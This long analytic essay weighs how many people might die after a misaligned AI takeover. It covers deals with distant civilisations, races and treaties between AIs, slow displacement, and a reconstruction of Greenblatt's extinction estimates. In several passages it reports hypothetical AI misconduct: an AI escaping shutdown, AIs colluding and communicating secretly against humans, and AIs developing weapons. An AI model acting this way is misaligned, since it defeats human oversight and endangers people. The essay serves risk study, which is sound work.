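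On these numbers, the chance of takeover and the chance of death given takeover are connected. Someone who thinks people almost never keep control of AI should expect little help from the worlds where they do. One commenter described the argument as multiplying whatever chance of success people already have.

Soares also pointed out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that people succeed in 20% of branches. Someone who can't tell whether a very large number is prime might put the chance at 50%, but the answer is the same in every branch. Similarly, the answer to whether humanity can control AI may already be nearly the same in every branch that starts from today, even though we don't know what it is.

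If success would take 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the share of branches that succeed is

(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³

With 10²¹ stars in each branch, the successful branches could then give each failed one only about a fortieth of a star, even if they gave away everything. Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the successful branches can no longer give each failed one a whole star. He didn't mean it as an estimate of humanity's position, though he guessed that a doomed Earth would probably need more than 75 lucky coincidences from now.

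Matolcsi replied that there is no reason to start counting from today. He would include any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same deal, even if its history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, because small changes then would lead to different people being born. But he thought that civilisations that diverged earlier would have less reason to care about us in particular, and many more failed worlds to rescue.

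Another commenter argued that anyone who works to make AI safe can't consistently believe that success is as rare as Soares suggested. Suppose that Soares's work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and that a chance event 35 years ago could have prevented his birth. Then chance events since that time can change the odds by at least that much, so success can't be far rarer than one in ten billion. The argument also works over ten years, if chance decides whether he loses a week's work to illness, though the minimum falls to about one in ten trillion. That is still about three billion times 3 × 10⁻²³.

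This seems a good reply to the most extreme version of Soares's objection, but the minimum it establishes is too low to be much comfort. If people succeeded in only one world in ten billion, they couldn't pay for a year's delay even with everything they had. They could afford the trillionth of resources that uploads might need, but it would take about 1% of their wealth.

### Which AI to pay

Soares's next objection was that a successful civilisation wouldn't know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. It would also have trouble working out which AI had killed its counterparts, and might spread its payments over so many possible AIs that each got almost nothing.

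Matolcsi answered that nobody needs to identify a particular AI. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of misaligned AI, 100 successful civilisations, and one takeover by each kind. Each successful civilisation picks a kind at random and compensates it with ten planets. On average, one civilisation picks the kind that wants obelisks. That AI gives up one planet where it rules and gets ten planets' worth of obelisks elsewhere. The same is true of the other 99 kinds, as long as the civilisations choose each kind about as often as it really occurs.

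Soares at first objected that inventing a plausible AI would be much easier than finding one that really existed, so an AI could be confident that it wasn't simulated. After a long exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were working out the terms in private, he persuaded Soares that the objection was wrong. One reason was that the outsiders could look for real alien species in their own region of space and wait until one was about to build a misaligned AI, so they wouldn't have to guess what the AI wanted.

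But Soares thought this also made the simulations unnecessary. The payers could buy the overthrown species from the AI afterwards, just as in the sale to aliens. He still considered such a sale more likely than a deal with distant humans, but accepted that an agreement might lead more aliens to pay than he had thought. Matolcsi would still run simulations, partly to protect people if the AI finds that there are no friendly aliens within its reach.

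### Insurance before anyone knows who fails

A civilisation that had already succeeded would need a reason to rescue strangers. One commenter suggested that civilisations could have entered a kind of mutual insurance while they were all still uncertain about their own future. This wouldn't require a formal agreement, as long as each was the sort of civilisation that pays to rescue others if it succeeds, and rescues only others of that sort.

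In the commenter's example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover, and each would spend up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being wiped out. Without insurance, each has a 50% chance of dying. With it, everyone survives unless AIs take over all three planets, which has a 12.5% chance.

Soares compared this to asking people to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. A competent civilisation could work out that it was unlikely to need rescuing and refuse to join. The commenter replied that people would want to join at age ten, before they knew who would smoke. Decision theorists have not settled whether an advanced civilisation would honour a deal that only made sense before it knew the outcome. Soares thought it would find better ways to insure itself.

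He also expected civilisations to tend to fail together. If controlling AI is too hard for civilisations like ours, nearly all of them will fail, and almost nobody will be left to pay. In the example, if the three planets always succeed or fail together, insurance leaves the chance of death at 50%. The commenter thought that, even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in 1,000 similar civilisations would keep control.

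Soares worked through what that might buy. If successful civilisations spend a millionth of their resources on rescues, one in 1,000 of them succeeds, and the AI wants 1,000 times the value of what it gives up, people get

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

or a trillionth of the AI's resources. That might be enough to keep people as uploads, but probably not to leave the Earth intact. Without the AI's thousandfold mark-up, they would get a billionth, which probably would be enough.

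Another participant gave a 30% chance that insurance would save people to a substantial extent, assuming that nothing cheaper had already done so. The participant also gave 15% to something like evidential cooperation and 10% to other schemes of this kind.

### Whether the winners would want to pay

A successful civilisation might prefer to spend its wealth at home. Matolcsi acknowledges that giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't care where it exists. Soares goes further and suggests that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones.

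Matolcsi replied that the decision doesn't need to be unanimous. Many people today would give up a few distant planets from their own share to save the Earth. If everyone alive now received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 people would together own about a 100-millionth of it.

Other commenters doubted that today's intentions would have much effect on what people did later. A child may promise to spend a future fortune on comic books, but the adult will probably ignore the promise. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million on toys. He worried that he would feel less strongly about the deal once he and his friends were safe, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. He later softened this to a promise to support the scheme unless a serious new objection appeared, because deals with unseen parties might also expose people to blackmail.

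Instead of paying a misaligned AI, the winners could simulate people who were about to die elsewhere and let them live on in the winners' own world. Soares thought distant rescuers might well prefer this. It wouldn't fully satisfy someone who wants particular people to survive where they are now, but it might satisfy a civilisation that mainly wants those lives to continue. If the winners chose this option, the AI would receive no payment and have no reason to spare anyone.

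### Rival bidders

Other aliens, or misaligned AI systems elsewhere, might also make the AI offers, but ask for something incompatible with free, living people, such as using the Earth for their own purposes or altering people to suit alien tastes. A successful human civilisation trying to save people would then have to outbid them.

Competing offers matter more for living people than for uploads, because an AI can sell the same scan to any number of buyers but can't both leave the Earth alone and turn it into something else. Matolcsi expects few buyers other than humans to care about the Earth in particular. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up ten of its own to change the fate of one that belongs to someone else, whereas people might do so to save their home.

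A misaligned AI could run simulations too. One commenter imagined an AI that takes over, then simulates many young AI systems like itself and rewards those that ignore people. A young AI would then have to consider whether it was more likely to be simulated by people or by such an AI. Matolcsi thought people would usually prevail because they would offer more for the Earth than it was worth to an AI. But if simulators had many different aims, a young AI might not be able to guess what they wanted and might decide to ignore them all.

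### Whether an AI would act on the argument in time

An AI would have to accept all this reasoning before it killed people, when it would be least able to check whether the reasoning was right. The commenter who suggested insurance pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after a takeover. At that stage it may not be able to predict distant civilisations well. If those civilisations know that the AI's early decisions don't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward it for sparing people then.

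Matolcsi's simulations would partly solve this, because the AI would only have to believe it might be in one. But the proposal then depends on how a particular AI thinks. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He doubts that an AI with such a simple outlook could take over the world, though he notes that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously. An AI might also want something the simulators would refuse to give it on moral grounds, which would leave it with little to gain by sparing people.

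An AI that wasn't sure outsiders would pay could scan everyone's brain, use the Earth as it liked, and decide whether to run the copies once it understood the argument better. On Matolcsi's scale, running the copies would earn it at most two planets, instead of the ten it would get for sparing the Earth. But if sparing the Earth would delay it by a year and lose it three galaxies, an AI that doubted it would ever be paid would probably choose the scans.

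## What changes when several AIs share power

Even if no outsider pays an AI to spare people, another AI on Earth might. In a multipolar takeover, power is divided among several AI systems with different aims. Millidge (2026) observes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that until recently most discussion assumed that one AI would control everything. Having several AIs could help people, because any one of the AIs might care enough to protect humans, but it could also harm people, because an AI racing against others may be unable to risk even a short delay.

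### One AI that cares, or one that doesn't

Suppose that five AIs hold power and each has a 35% chance of caring slightly about people. If their values are independent, the chance that at least one of them cares is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%

That AI could offer the other four resources to leave people alone. It would have to cover everyone's losses, so if it held a fifth of all resources, it would give up five times as large a share of its wealth as a sole ruler would. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its wealth could then cover the losses from a delay of one year instead of five. Redwood Research thinks protecting the Earth would probably take less than a year.

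The same arithmetic can also raise the risk to people. If each of the five AIs has a 30% chance of expanding in a way that ruins the Earth, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

| Number of independent AIs | At least one cares slightly | At least one expands destructively |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 2 | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 88% | 83% |
| 10 | 99% | 97% |

Among five independent AIs, there is a 72% chance that at least one cares about people and at least one other expands destructively, assuming no single AI does both. Whether people survive then depends on whether the AI that cares can get the destructive one to stop, either by force or by giving it something in return.

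The AIs' values may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and training data, and some of the AIs could be copies or descendants of one system. If all five share the same values, the chances fall to 35% and 30%. If three come from one developer and two from another, and each developer's systems share values, the chances are 58% and 51%, the same as for two independent AIs.

Similar values wouldn't guarantee peace between AIs. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs to be either clearly selfish or unsure what they would value after reflection, and therefore unsure whether other AIs would end up with the same goals. A reader replied that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect misaligned AIs to converge on similar ones. Selfishness is a more serious obstacle to peace, because two copies of a selfish AI would each want power for itself and could fight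 each other despite identical training. Both copies might also not care about people.

Because all the AIs on Earth share one atmosphere, one that doesn't care about people could harm them even if the others held back. Suppose the five AIs have equal industries that double every year, and that together they would make large areas too hot for people after ten years. If four of them produced no heat, the fifth's industry would have to grow to five times its ten-year size to have the same effect, which would take only another two years and four months.

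An AI that cared about humans could still build shelters or keep uploaded human minds on its own territory without anyone's permission, as long as its rivals didn't attack them. Dividing power among AIs with independent values could therefore make mass death more likely but extinction less likely.

### Why a race makes restraint expensive

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano pointed out that AI systems as a group gain almost nothing in the long run by developing a couple of days faster, but one of them can win a much larger share of the resources that way. The table shows how large this effect could be if two AIs start with equal industries, one stops growing for a month while people move to safety, and the two later divide all reachable resources in proportion to the size of their industries.

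| Time for industry to double | Final share of the AI that paused | Loss compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 49% | 3% |
| One month | 33% | 33% |
| One week | 5% | 91% |

If both AIs paused, each would lose only about one part in 60 billion. But if one paused alone and was willing to give up a billionth of its resources, it would have to resume in less than a tenth of a second, even at the slowest of these growth rates.

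The table exaggerates the problem in some ways, because an AI could keep most of its industry growing while it built shelters, and early borders would make a rival's later lead less important. But the gap between a tenth of a second and a month is so large that slight caring would probably fail to save people in an unrestrained race. Redwood Research lists a race between AIs that can't coordinate among the main reasons it might not.

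Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. To win a war with an equal, an AI might have to grow as fast as possible or take people's resources, even if it would have spared people in peacetime. Soares answered that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would end such a conflict quickly.

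The state of the industry gives Christiano's view some support. Several companies were close to the lead at the beginning of 2026, according to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. But a small lead could become decisive if AI systems improved quickly enough. In the scenario, two American companies are one month behind the leader, which is a large gap when an AI's abilities or industry double every few weeks.

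If Soares is right that one AI would win quickly, people lose the protection that several independent AIs might offer, but they also avoid the race. The outcome then depends on that AI's values.

### What a deal to spare people would need

If the AIs can agree to slow down together, sparing people again takes very few resources. They would need a way to bargain and enforce the agreement, and at least one of them would have to want it to cover people.

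The AI Futures Project's scenario describes such a bargain. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 escapes when its developer shuts it down, and allies with a misaligned Chinese AI, Deep-2. They gain influence over drones and missiles and start to develop biological weapons, but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. A third AI, Elara-3, is aligned with its developers and has far more computing power, so it will soon overtake them both.

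The two misaligned AIs offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3 in return for most of space. Elara-3 accepts, partly because a war would kill so many people. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

Elara-3 cares about people a great deal. An AI that cared only slightly would never give up three-quarters of space for them. Most of that concession is for avoiding a war, however, and the misaligned AIs have little interest in the Earth. More realistically, an AI that cared slightly could ask for people's safety as a minor extra term while negotiating a peace it wanted anyway, and its rivals would have little reason to refuse.

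Enforcing the bargain is harder than agreeing to it, because each AI would like to cooperate until it could win alone, and then cheat. Earlier in the same scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2's predecessor deal with this through something like a corporate merger. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout one company's operations, so that each system depends on the other.

For the larger deal, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until the first ones are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power available for AI, cut high-speed connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. The AIs still aren't entirely sure they have given Consensus-1 the goals they intended.

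The AI Futures Project considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows. It explored the successful version largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the events, found them a little too fast and too optimistic, although he said similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. The scenario is more useful for showing what enforcement might require than for judging how often it would work.

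One reader objected that "ownership" would mean little at this scale, since today's ways of acquiring and protecting computing power would soon stop working. Another replied that the AIs would own whatever Consensus-1's robotic police force let them keep. If so, people's safety would depend on the enforcer's goals, which would have to include protecting them for as long as they lived on Earth. A treaty that only stopped the race would not be enough, because AIs at peace could still build so much that the planet became uninhabitable.

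Another weakness of paying rivals to leave people alone is that the idea may overlook threats. Richard Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, argues that economic reasoning tends to do this because it usually assumes that everyone acts in their own interest at each moment. He lists paying AI systems to cooperate with people among the ideas that rely too heavily on economics. His main examples, though, are human institutions, such as courts that punish a crime even when the punishment costs society more than the crime did.

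Threats could be a problem between AIs too. If one AI will give up resources to protect people, the others have a reason to threaten those people, and an AI with no plans for the Earth could invent some. Suppose that a rival would lose one part in 60 billion of its resources by sparing people, and that a protector with equal resources would give up to a billionth of its own. A rival that wanted only fair compensation would accept the smaller amount, but one that made threats could hold out for nearly 60 times as much and later demand more.

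People would survive as long as the AI protecting them kept making concessions to its rivals. But if it refused on principle to give in to threats, a rival might carry them out. Ngo notes that countries that give up some territory find it harder to convince others that they will defend the rest. An AI that cared about people would probably do better to get their safety into a treaty that all the AIs enforced than to keep making concessions to each rival.

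### Whether the AIs would leave people out

A peaceful settlement between AIs can still be fatal to humans. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*'s race ending reach a settlement, but neither wants people protected, so the settlement doesn't save anyone.

Yudkowsky has argued that 20 superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code and so couldn't take part in the agreements. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes two ways the AIs might cooperate. They could reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices, or they could build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own.

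The essay considers these methods plausible but unnecessary, and offers a simpler explanation based on colonial history. In its example, a pre-industrial tribe's land lies between two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two nations talk to each other much more often than to him. His chosen ally hints at the offer to win a small diplomatic advantage, the other nation guesses what is happening and makes a better proposal, and the two nations divide the tribe's land between them.

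Many historical cases support this. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (Raemon, 2025) gives the example of European countries dividing up Africa without much regard for what Africans wanted. Siam, now Thailand, is one exception. It lost territory to both Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because each preferred a buffer between their colonies.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt that people could protect themselves by playing AIs off against one another. An AI wouldn't risk a deal over entire star systems for a few extra paperclips today. But the essay assumes that none of the AIs values people for their own sake, so it doesn't answer the argument that one of them might. People excluded from the negotiations could still survive if one of the AIs taking part wanted to keep them alive.

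A commenter on Raemon's essay compared people living under an AI that cared slightly about them to a family dog. A family may love its dog, but it doesn't ask the dog whether to move house, and the only good flats in the new city may not allow pets. The AI might similarly give up on people for something it wanted more.

A commenter on the colonial comparison thought that AIs that were at least partly aligned would naturally unite around their shared concern for humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might form an opposing coalition out of necessity. An alliance of partly aligned AIs would help humanity, since several AIs that each cared slightly could split the resources needed to protect it. But if humanity made up only a billionth of each AI's concerns, it seems unlikely to decide which side the AI took. AIs would more likely choose allies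 for their military strength or for help with their main goals.

People have more to bargain with before a takeover. One commenter argued that a single AI faction could side with people and report the others' plot. Someone replied that people are unlikely to make a believable offer of a large share of all future resources, and that the AIs would probably find a way to communicate secretly. Another commenter doubted that AIs belonging to different companies could inspect each other's code as easily as this assumes, since each company would be looking for signs of disloyalty in its own systems. This disagreement is mainly about how likely a takeover is, because after a takeover there is no plot left to report.

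### Slow displacement

Competition could also kill people gradually, without a war or a broken treaty. Raemon imagines a fairly optimistic future in which superintelligence arrives smoothly and is somewhat nice, defences stop the worst accidents, and the first AI economy leaves the Earth as a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

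Raemon's reason is that digital minds will evolve. They are easy to copy and modify, so there will soon be many kinds. Some will care more than others about seizing resources, and their descendants will inherit this trait. Raemon writes that "it only takes one" such lineage. At first the Solar System will have enough unused matter for everyone. When that runs out, the lineages that took the most will also be the strongest, and the protected Earth will be one of the few things left to take.

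The AIs would also think much faster than people, so they could experience hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in a single year. Distant successors of the first generation might disregard an agreement that it sincerely meant to keep.

Raemon illustrates the temptation with the video game Factorio, in which the player builds factories on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures and lost a lot of time looking for an oil field that wasn't inside one of their colonies. Later, destroying a small encampment that kept attacking a mine would have been far easier than defending the mine. A game is weak evidence about superintelligence, but this one shows how restraint can take more time and effort as an industry grows, even for someone who began with good intentions.

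How quickly evolution would remove concern for people depends on how much that concern slows an AI's growth. If an AI spends a share f of its resources on people in each generation, and a rival spends nothing but is otherwise the same, then after n generations the AI's size relative to its rival is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If an AI spends a billionth of its resources on protecting people each generation, it falls behind a rival that spends nothing on them by only one part in a million after 1,000 generations. This supports Christiano's point that selection barely acts against slight caring. But if protecting people in a crowded Solar System takes a tenth of the AI's resources, it will be about 38,000 times smaller than its rival after just 100 generations. Slight caring could therefore survive for a very long time in AIs that no longer acted on it. One commenter added that AIs might deliberately make themselves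 ruthless to win, rather than wait for evolution.

In a comment that Raemon recommends, Eli Tyre concluded that AIs caring slightly about people would save them only if at least some of the early AIs cared and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations of competition had passed. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, because wasting shared resources on a contest seems foolish. The question is how much selection happens first. Raemon agrees that coordination would probably solve the problem if it came early enough, but thinks that even a year's delay might be too long.

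Tyre also pointed out that a patient AI could keep its values through the race by behaving exactly like its most ruthless rivals for as long as necessary, then acting on its other wishes after everyone had reached a secure agreement. The AI would still care about people, but there might be none left by then, except perhaps as stored brain scans.

Another reader noted that if an AI could defend a region of space against any attack, falling behind would mean losing the distant galaxies rather than dying out. Raemon accepts that defence may have the advantage early on, but doubts that a defender could hold out against whoever had first seized whole stars and galaxies. Neither has much evidence about how wars between such powers would go. A well-defended Earth would also need protection from waste heat and the loss of its sunlight, which are harder to prevent than an invasion.

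Raemon calls the prediction a moderately confident guess, and it depends on a long series of assumptions. Existing forecasts also don't cover it well. Christiano's 2023 figures for mass death cover only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they would miss most of these deaths. Redwood Research's 300-year limit would include them, but only if the gradual loss of power counted as a takeover. It might not if the AIs gained power through trade and largely kept their promises to people until after they had it.

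## Combining the parts into one estimate

An AI's concern for people, payments from outsiders, races between AIs and violence during a takeover could all affect how many people die. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, estimated and combined these factors numerically in the organisation's 2025 notes. He called the notes low-effort and left out some of the arithmetic, but they contain enough detail to rebuild the calculation and see which guesses affect the result most.

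### The 2025 estimate, line by line

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that a takeover has happened, and an extinction counts only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. One reader had to reread the forum version to check whether the 25% chance of extinction in its conclusion was conditional on takeover. Greenblatt then added the condition there, but the conclusion on Redwood Research's blog still omits it, so a hurried reader could mistake the 25% for the overall chance of extinction.

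The calculation starts with industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that a slight motive is enough gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

Greenblatt then gives a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. If a large motive were always enough, the failure rate would fall from 20% to about 13%. He lowers it only to 15%. People are then safe from industrial expansion in 85% × 85%, or 72%, of takeovers, and unsafe in the other 28%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so he lowers this to a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die.

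He puts extinction from expansion at 15% without explaining the figure. It equals the chance that an AI has no motive at all to spare people. The estimate would follow if an AI with no such motive killed everyone, while an AI with too weak a motive killed many people but kept some alive, perhaps in shelters.

Expansion kills about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that. Futures where a high fraction of people die but some survive add seven points, which is consistent with a tenth of takeovers killing 70% of people on average. Smaller disasters add about seven more.

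| Cause | Many people die | Extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction only by escaping all of them:

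P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt rounds this up to 25%. The result would be 23% if no two causes ever occurred in the same future, and 19% if hostile or distorted motives caused extinction only in futures where another cause would have done so anyway. Assuming that the causes are independent therefore makes fairly little difference to the estimate.

The expected death toll is calculated the same way. The second row also requires an assumption about the average toll in its non-extinction cases, and a figure of 70% gives an expected toll of about 7%. The expected share of people who survive all three causes is then 0.71 × 0.93 × 0.75, or about 50%, so the expected death toll is also about 50%. Greenblatt reaches the same total from a 25% chance of extinction and a 35% average toll in the other futures. The unrounded figures are 22% and 36%, so his two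 roundings nearly cancel out.

He gives no overall chance of mass death, but his inputs imply a range. With an average death toll of 25% of humanity, the takeover itself could kill more than half in anywhere from 5% to 45% of cases. If "many people" and "a high fraction" both mean more than half of humanity, and a single cause has to kill that many, the chance of mass death is between 34% and 62%.

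### His earlier and later figures

Greenblatt had already given rough numbers in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He revised them twice there, and revised his view again in the discussion of his own notes. The table lists these figures chronologically, although the edit in the third row has no date. The computed extinction figures use his original guess that two-thirds of takeovers that kill more than 99% of people would kill everyone.

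| Source | More than half die | More than 99% die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | – | 50% | 33% (computed) |
| Reply in the same thread | – | About a third | 22% (computed) |
| Edit to the first comment | 40% | 20% | 13% (computed) |
| 2025 notes | 34–62% (computed) | – | About 25% |
| Comment on the notes | 35% from expansion alone | – | 25% for something like extinction |

The apparent rise from 13% to 25% may partly reflect a change of definition. In the first comment, Greenblatt did not count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live a normal lifespan but ended human civilisation afterwards. Under the 300-year rule in the notes, that would usually count as extinction.

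The last row is also ambiguous. Greenblatt wrote that mass death from rapid expansion now seemed more likely, "maybe 35%", and then gave 25% for something effectively like extinction. If the 25% covers every cause, it is unchanged from the notes. If it covers only expansion, it replaces the 15%, and the chance of extinction from all causes rises to about 32%. Either way, the expected death toll rises only to around 55–57%.

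### Where the 85% comes from

The notes don't divide the 85% between an AI's own concern and trade with outsiders. In the discussion, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worth spending that much, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth is equivalent to a delay of about six months.

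If caring and trade are independent, the chance that at least one of them applies is

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

which almost matches the original 85%. If they overlap completely, so that every AI that cares would also have been paid, the chance is only 75%. Greenblatt agreed that the two are correlated. For instance, if people on reflection wouldn't want to rescue people elsewhere, that would count against both trade and kind AIs.

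The conditions on the 75% could matter more than the correlation. The table shows what happens if those conditions hold only some of the time. Like the notes, it assumes that a motive fails to protect people 15% of the time, but it omits the small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand.

| Chance that the trade conditions hold | Some motive, if independent | Mass death from expansion | Some motive, if fully overlapping | Mass death from expansion |
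|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 29% | 75% | 36% |
| 80% | 74% | 37% | 60% | 49% |
| 50% | 59% | 50% | 38% | 68% |

His revised 35% for mass death from expansion is close to the 36% in the top row, but that row ignores the conditions completely. Someone who accepted his 35% and 75% but gave even odds that the AI would both care about acausal trade and find no better offer should put mass death from expansion at 50% or more.

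Greenblatt's other answers varied. Elsewhere in the discussion on Redwood Research's notes, he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50%, then added that kindness and trade were each more than 50% likely. He also guessed that 60% of his reason to expect a motive came from trade and 40% from caring. If caring has a 50% chance and trade an independent 75% chance, the chance of at least one is 88%. So the 85% is a fair summary of his views if the conditions usually hold, but it depends mostly on trade.

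### Replacing his numbers with his critics'

The commenter who put the chance of any motive to spare humans at no more than 10–15% accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument. That figure included about 1% for trade with humans elsewhere in reality and 5–10% for aliens. If it replaces Greenblatt's figure and the other inputs stay the same, people would be safe from expansion in 9–13% of takeovers. About nine in ten takeovers would end in mass death, the chance of extinction would be 86–91%, and the expected death toll would be 91–94% of humanity.

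Changing this one input is therefore enough to move nearly all the way from Redwood Research's estimate to Soares's. Soares's tentative 2023 estimate of a 90% chance of extinction requires an 11% chance of some motive, and a 99% chance of extinction requires about a 1% chance.

Soares answered the notes on Twitter without giving numbers. He agreed with Greenblatt that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep humanity as something like zoo animals. But he thought any weak preference it had about people would probably become distorted. He also doubted that a sale to aliens was more than 50% likely, and expected most versions of it to include a step that people would call death. The first objection lowers the chance that the AI cares about people. The second lowers the chance of a useful trade and means that some of the people Greenblatt counts as survivors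 would be counted as dead.

Another commenter gave upper limits instead of estimates. Trade was no more than 50% likely to save people from something like death, in this person's view, and niceness no more than about 25% likely. If the two are independent, people are saved in at most about 63% of takeovers. The commenter's actual estimates were lower, especially for trade, which would have been below 1% if not for doubts about the reasoning. If trade saves almost nobody, at least about three-quarters of takeovers end in something like death.

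Other critics accepted that an AI might have a motive but doubted it would be enough. The commenter who compared people to apples and galaxies to peaches said that Greenblatt's 20% failure rate was "backwards", because slight motives fail by default. Raising the rate to 80% cuts the chance that people are safe from expansion from 68% to 17%. But a large motive should still suffice. If 30% of AIs have a large motive, another 55% have a smaller one, and a fifth of that second group spare people, the chance of safety is 41%.

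The 30% figure therefore matters much more to some forecasters than to others. In Greenblatt's own calculation, it lowers the failure rate only from 20% to 15%. Someone who thinks slight motives usually fail gets most of their hope from it, even though it is one of Greenblatt's least supported numbers.

Another commenter gave about a 50% chance that an AI would end up maximising whatever it cared about most and ignoring its weaker preferences. That would remove much of the protection humans might get from an AI caring about them a little. It would weaken the argument from trade less, because an AI with a single goal would still want to trade for whatever advanced that goal.

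### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting results are a 22% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 50%.

| Input | Change | Extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some motive to spare people | From 85% to 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Motive not enough | From 15% to 50% | 22% | 64% |
| Average toll of the takeover itself | From 25% to 50% | 22% | 67% |
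| Extinction from the takeover itself | From 5% to 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Hostile or distorted motives | Both figures doubled | 26% | 54% |
| Average toll when expansion kills many but not all | From 70% to 95% | 22% | 52% |

Only the chance of some motive greatly changes both a randomly chosen person's risk of death and the risk of extinction. The number of people who die in the takeover itself matters almost as much for the person's risk, but hardly affects extinction unless some takeovers kill everyone. Hostile motives and the exact toll of a partial disaster make little difference over these ranges.

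Extinction stays at 22% in the second row because, in the calculation, some people survive whenever an AI has any motive to spare them. Levin doubts that outcomes between very few deaths and near-total extinction are common. If expansion killed everyone in every takeover where it kills a high fraction of people, Greenblatt's 15% would become 25%, and extinction from all causes would rise to 32%. That increase is sizeable but much smaller than the effect of replacing the 85% with 10–15%.

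### Evidence and judgement

The best-supported part of the estimate is the small share of resources an AI would lose by waiting. A better estimate of the delay would matter mainly if the AI put a fixed value on people.

Coups and studies of nuclear war and pandemics can also help estimate how many people the takeover itself would kill. An article in Scientific American argues that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and scattered to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. This supports a low probability of extinction by nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence about takeovers in general, since an AI could combine several weapons or hunt the survivors.

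Tests of current models offer some evidence about whether an AI would care about humans, but they can't yet show what a superintelligence would want after reflection. Greenblatt's estimate depends most on the chance that outsiders would trade with the AI to spare humans, which is among the hardest numbers to check because it rests almost entirely on judgement.

Freitas-Groff (2023) started instead from history, collecting in *AI Reference Classes* sets of events that a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI might resemble. In the resulting estimates, the expected share of control over the world that AI would gain was far larger than the chance of human extinction. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and advised readers to adjust the results by intuition.

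The gap suggests that AI could gain a great deal of power without killing everyone, but an expected share of control can't replace Greenblatt's 25% because it isn't a probability of takeover. If AI systems were certain to gain exactly a tenth of all power, their expected share would be 10% but the chance of a takeover would be zero.

### Models built in other ways

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, compares four layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity survives if any one layer works, so the result depends on how reliable each layer is and whether the holes line up. Four layers that each had a 50% chance of failing would all fail about 6% of the time if their failures were independent, but 50% of the time if they always failed together. Greenblatt's two motives are like two such layers, so their overlap matters.

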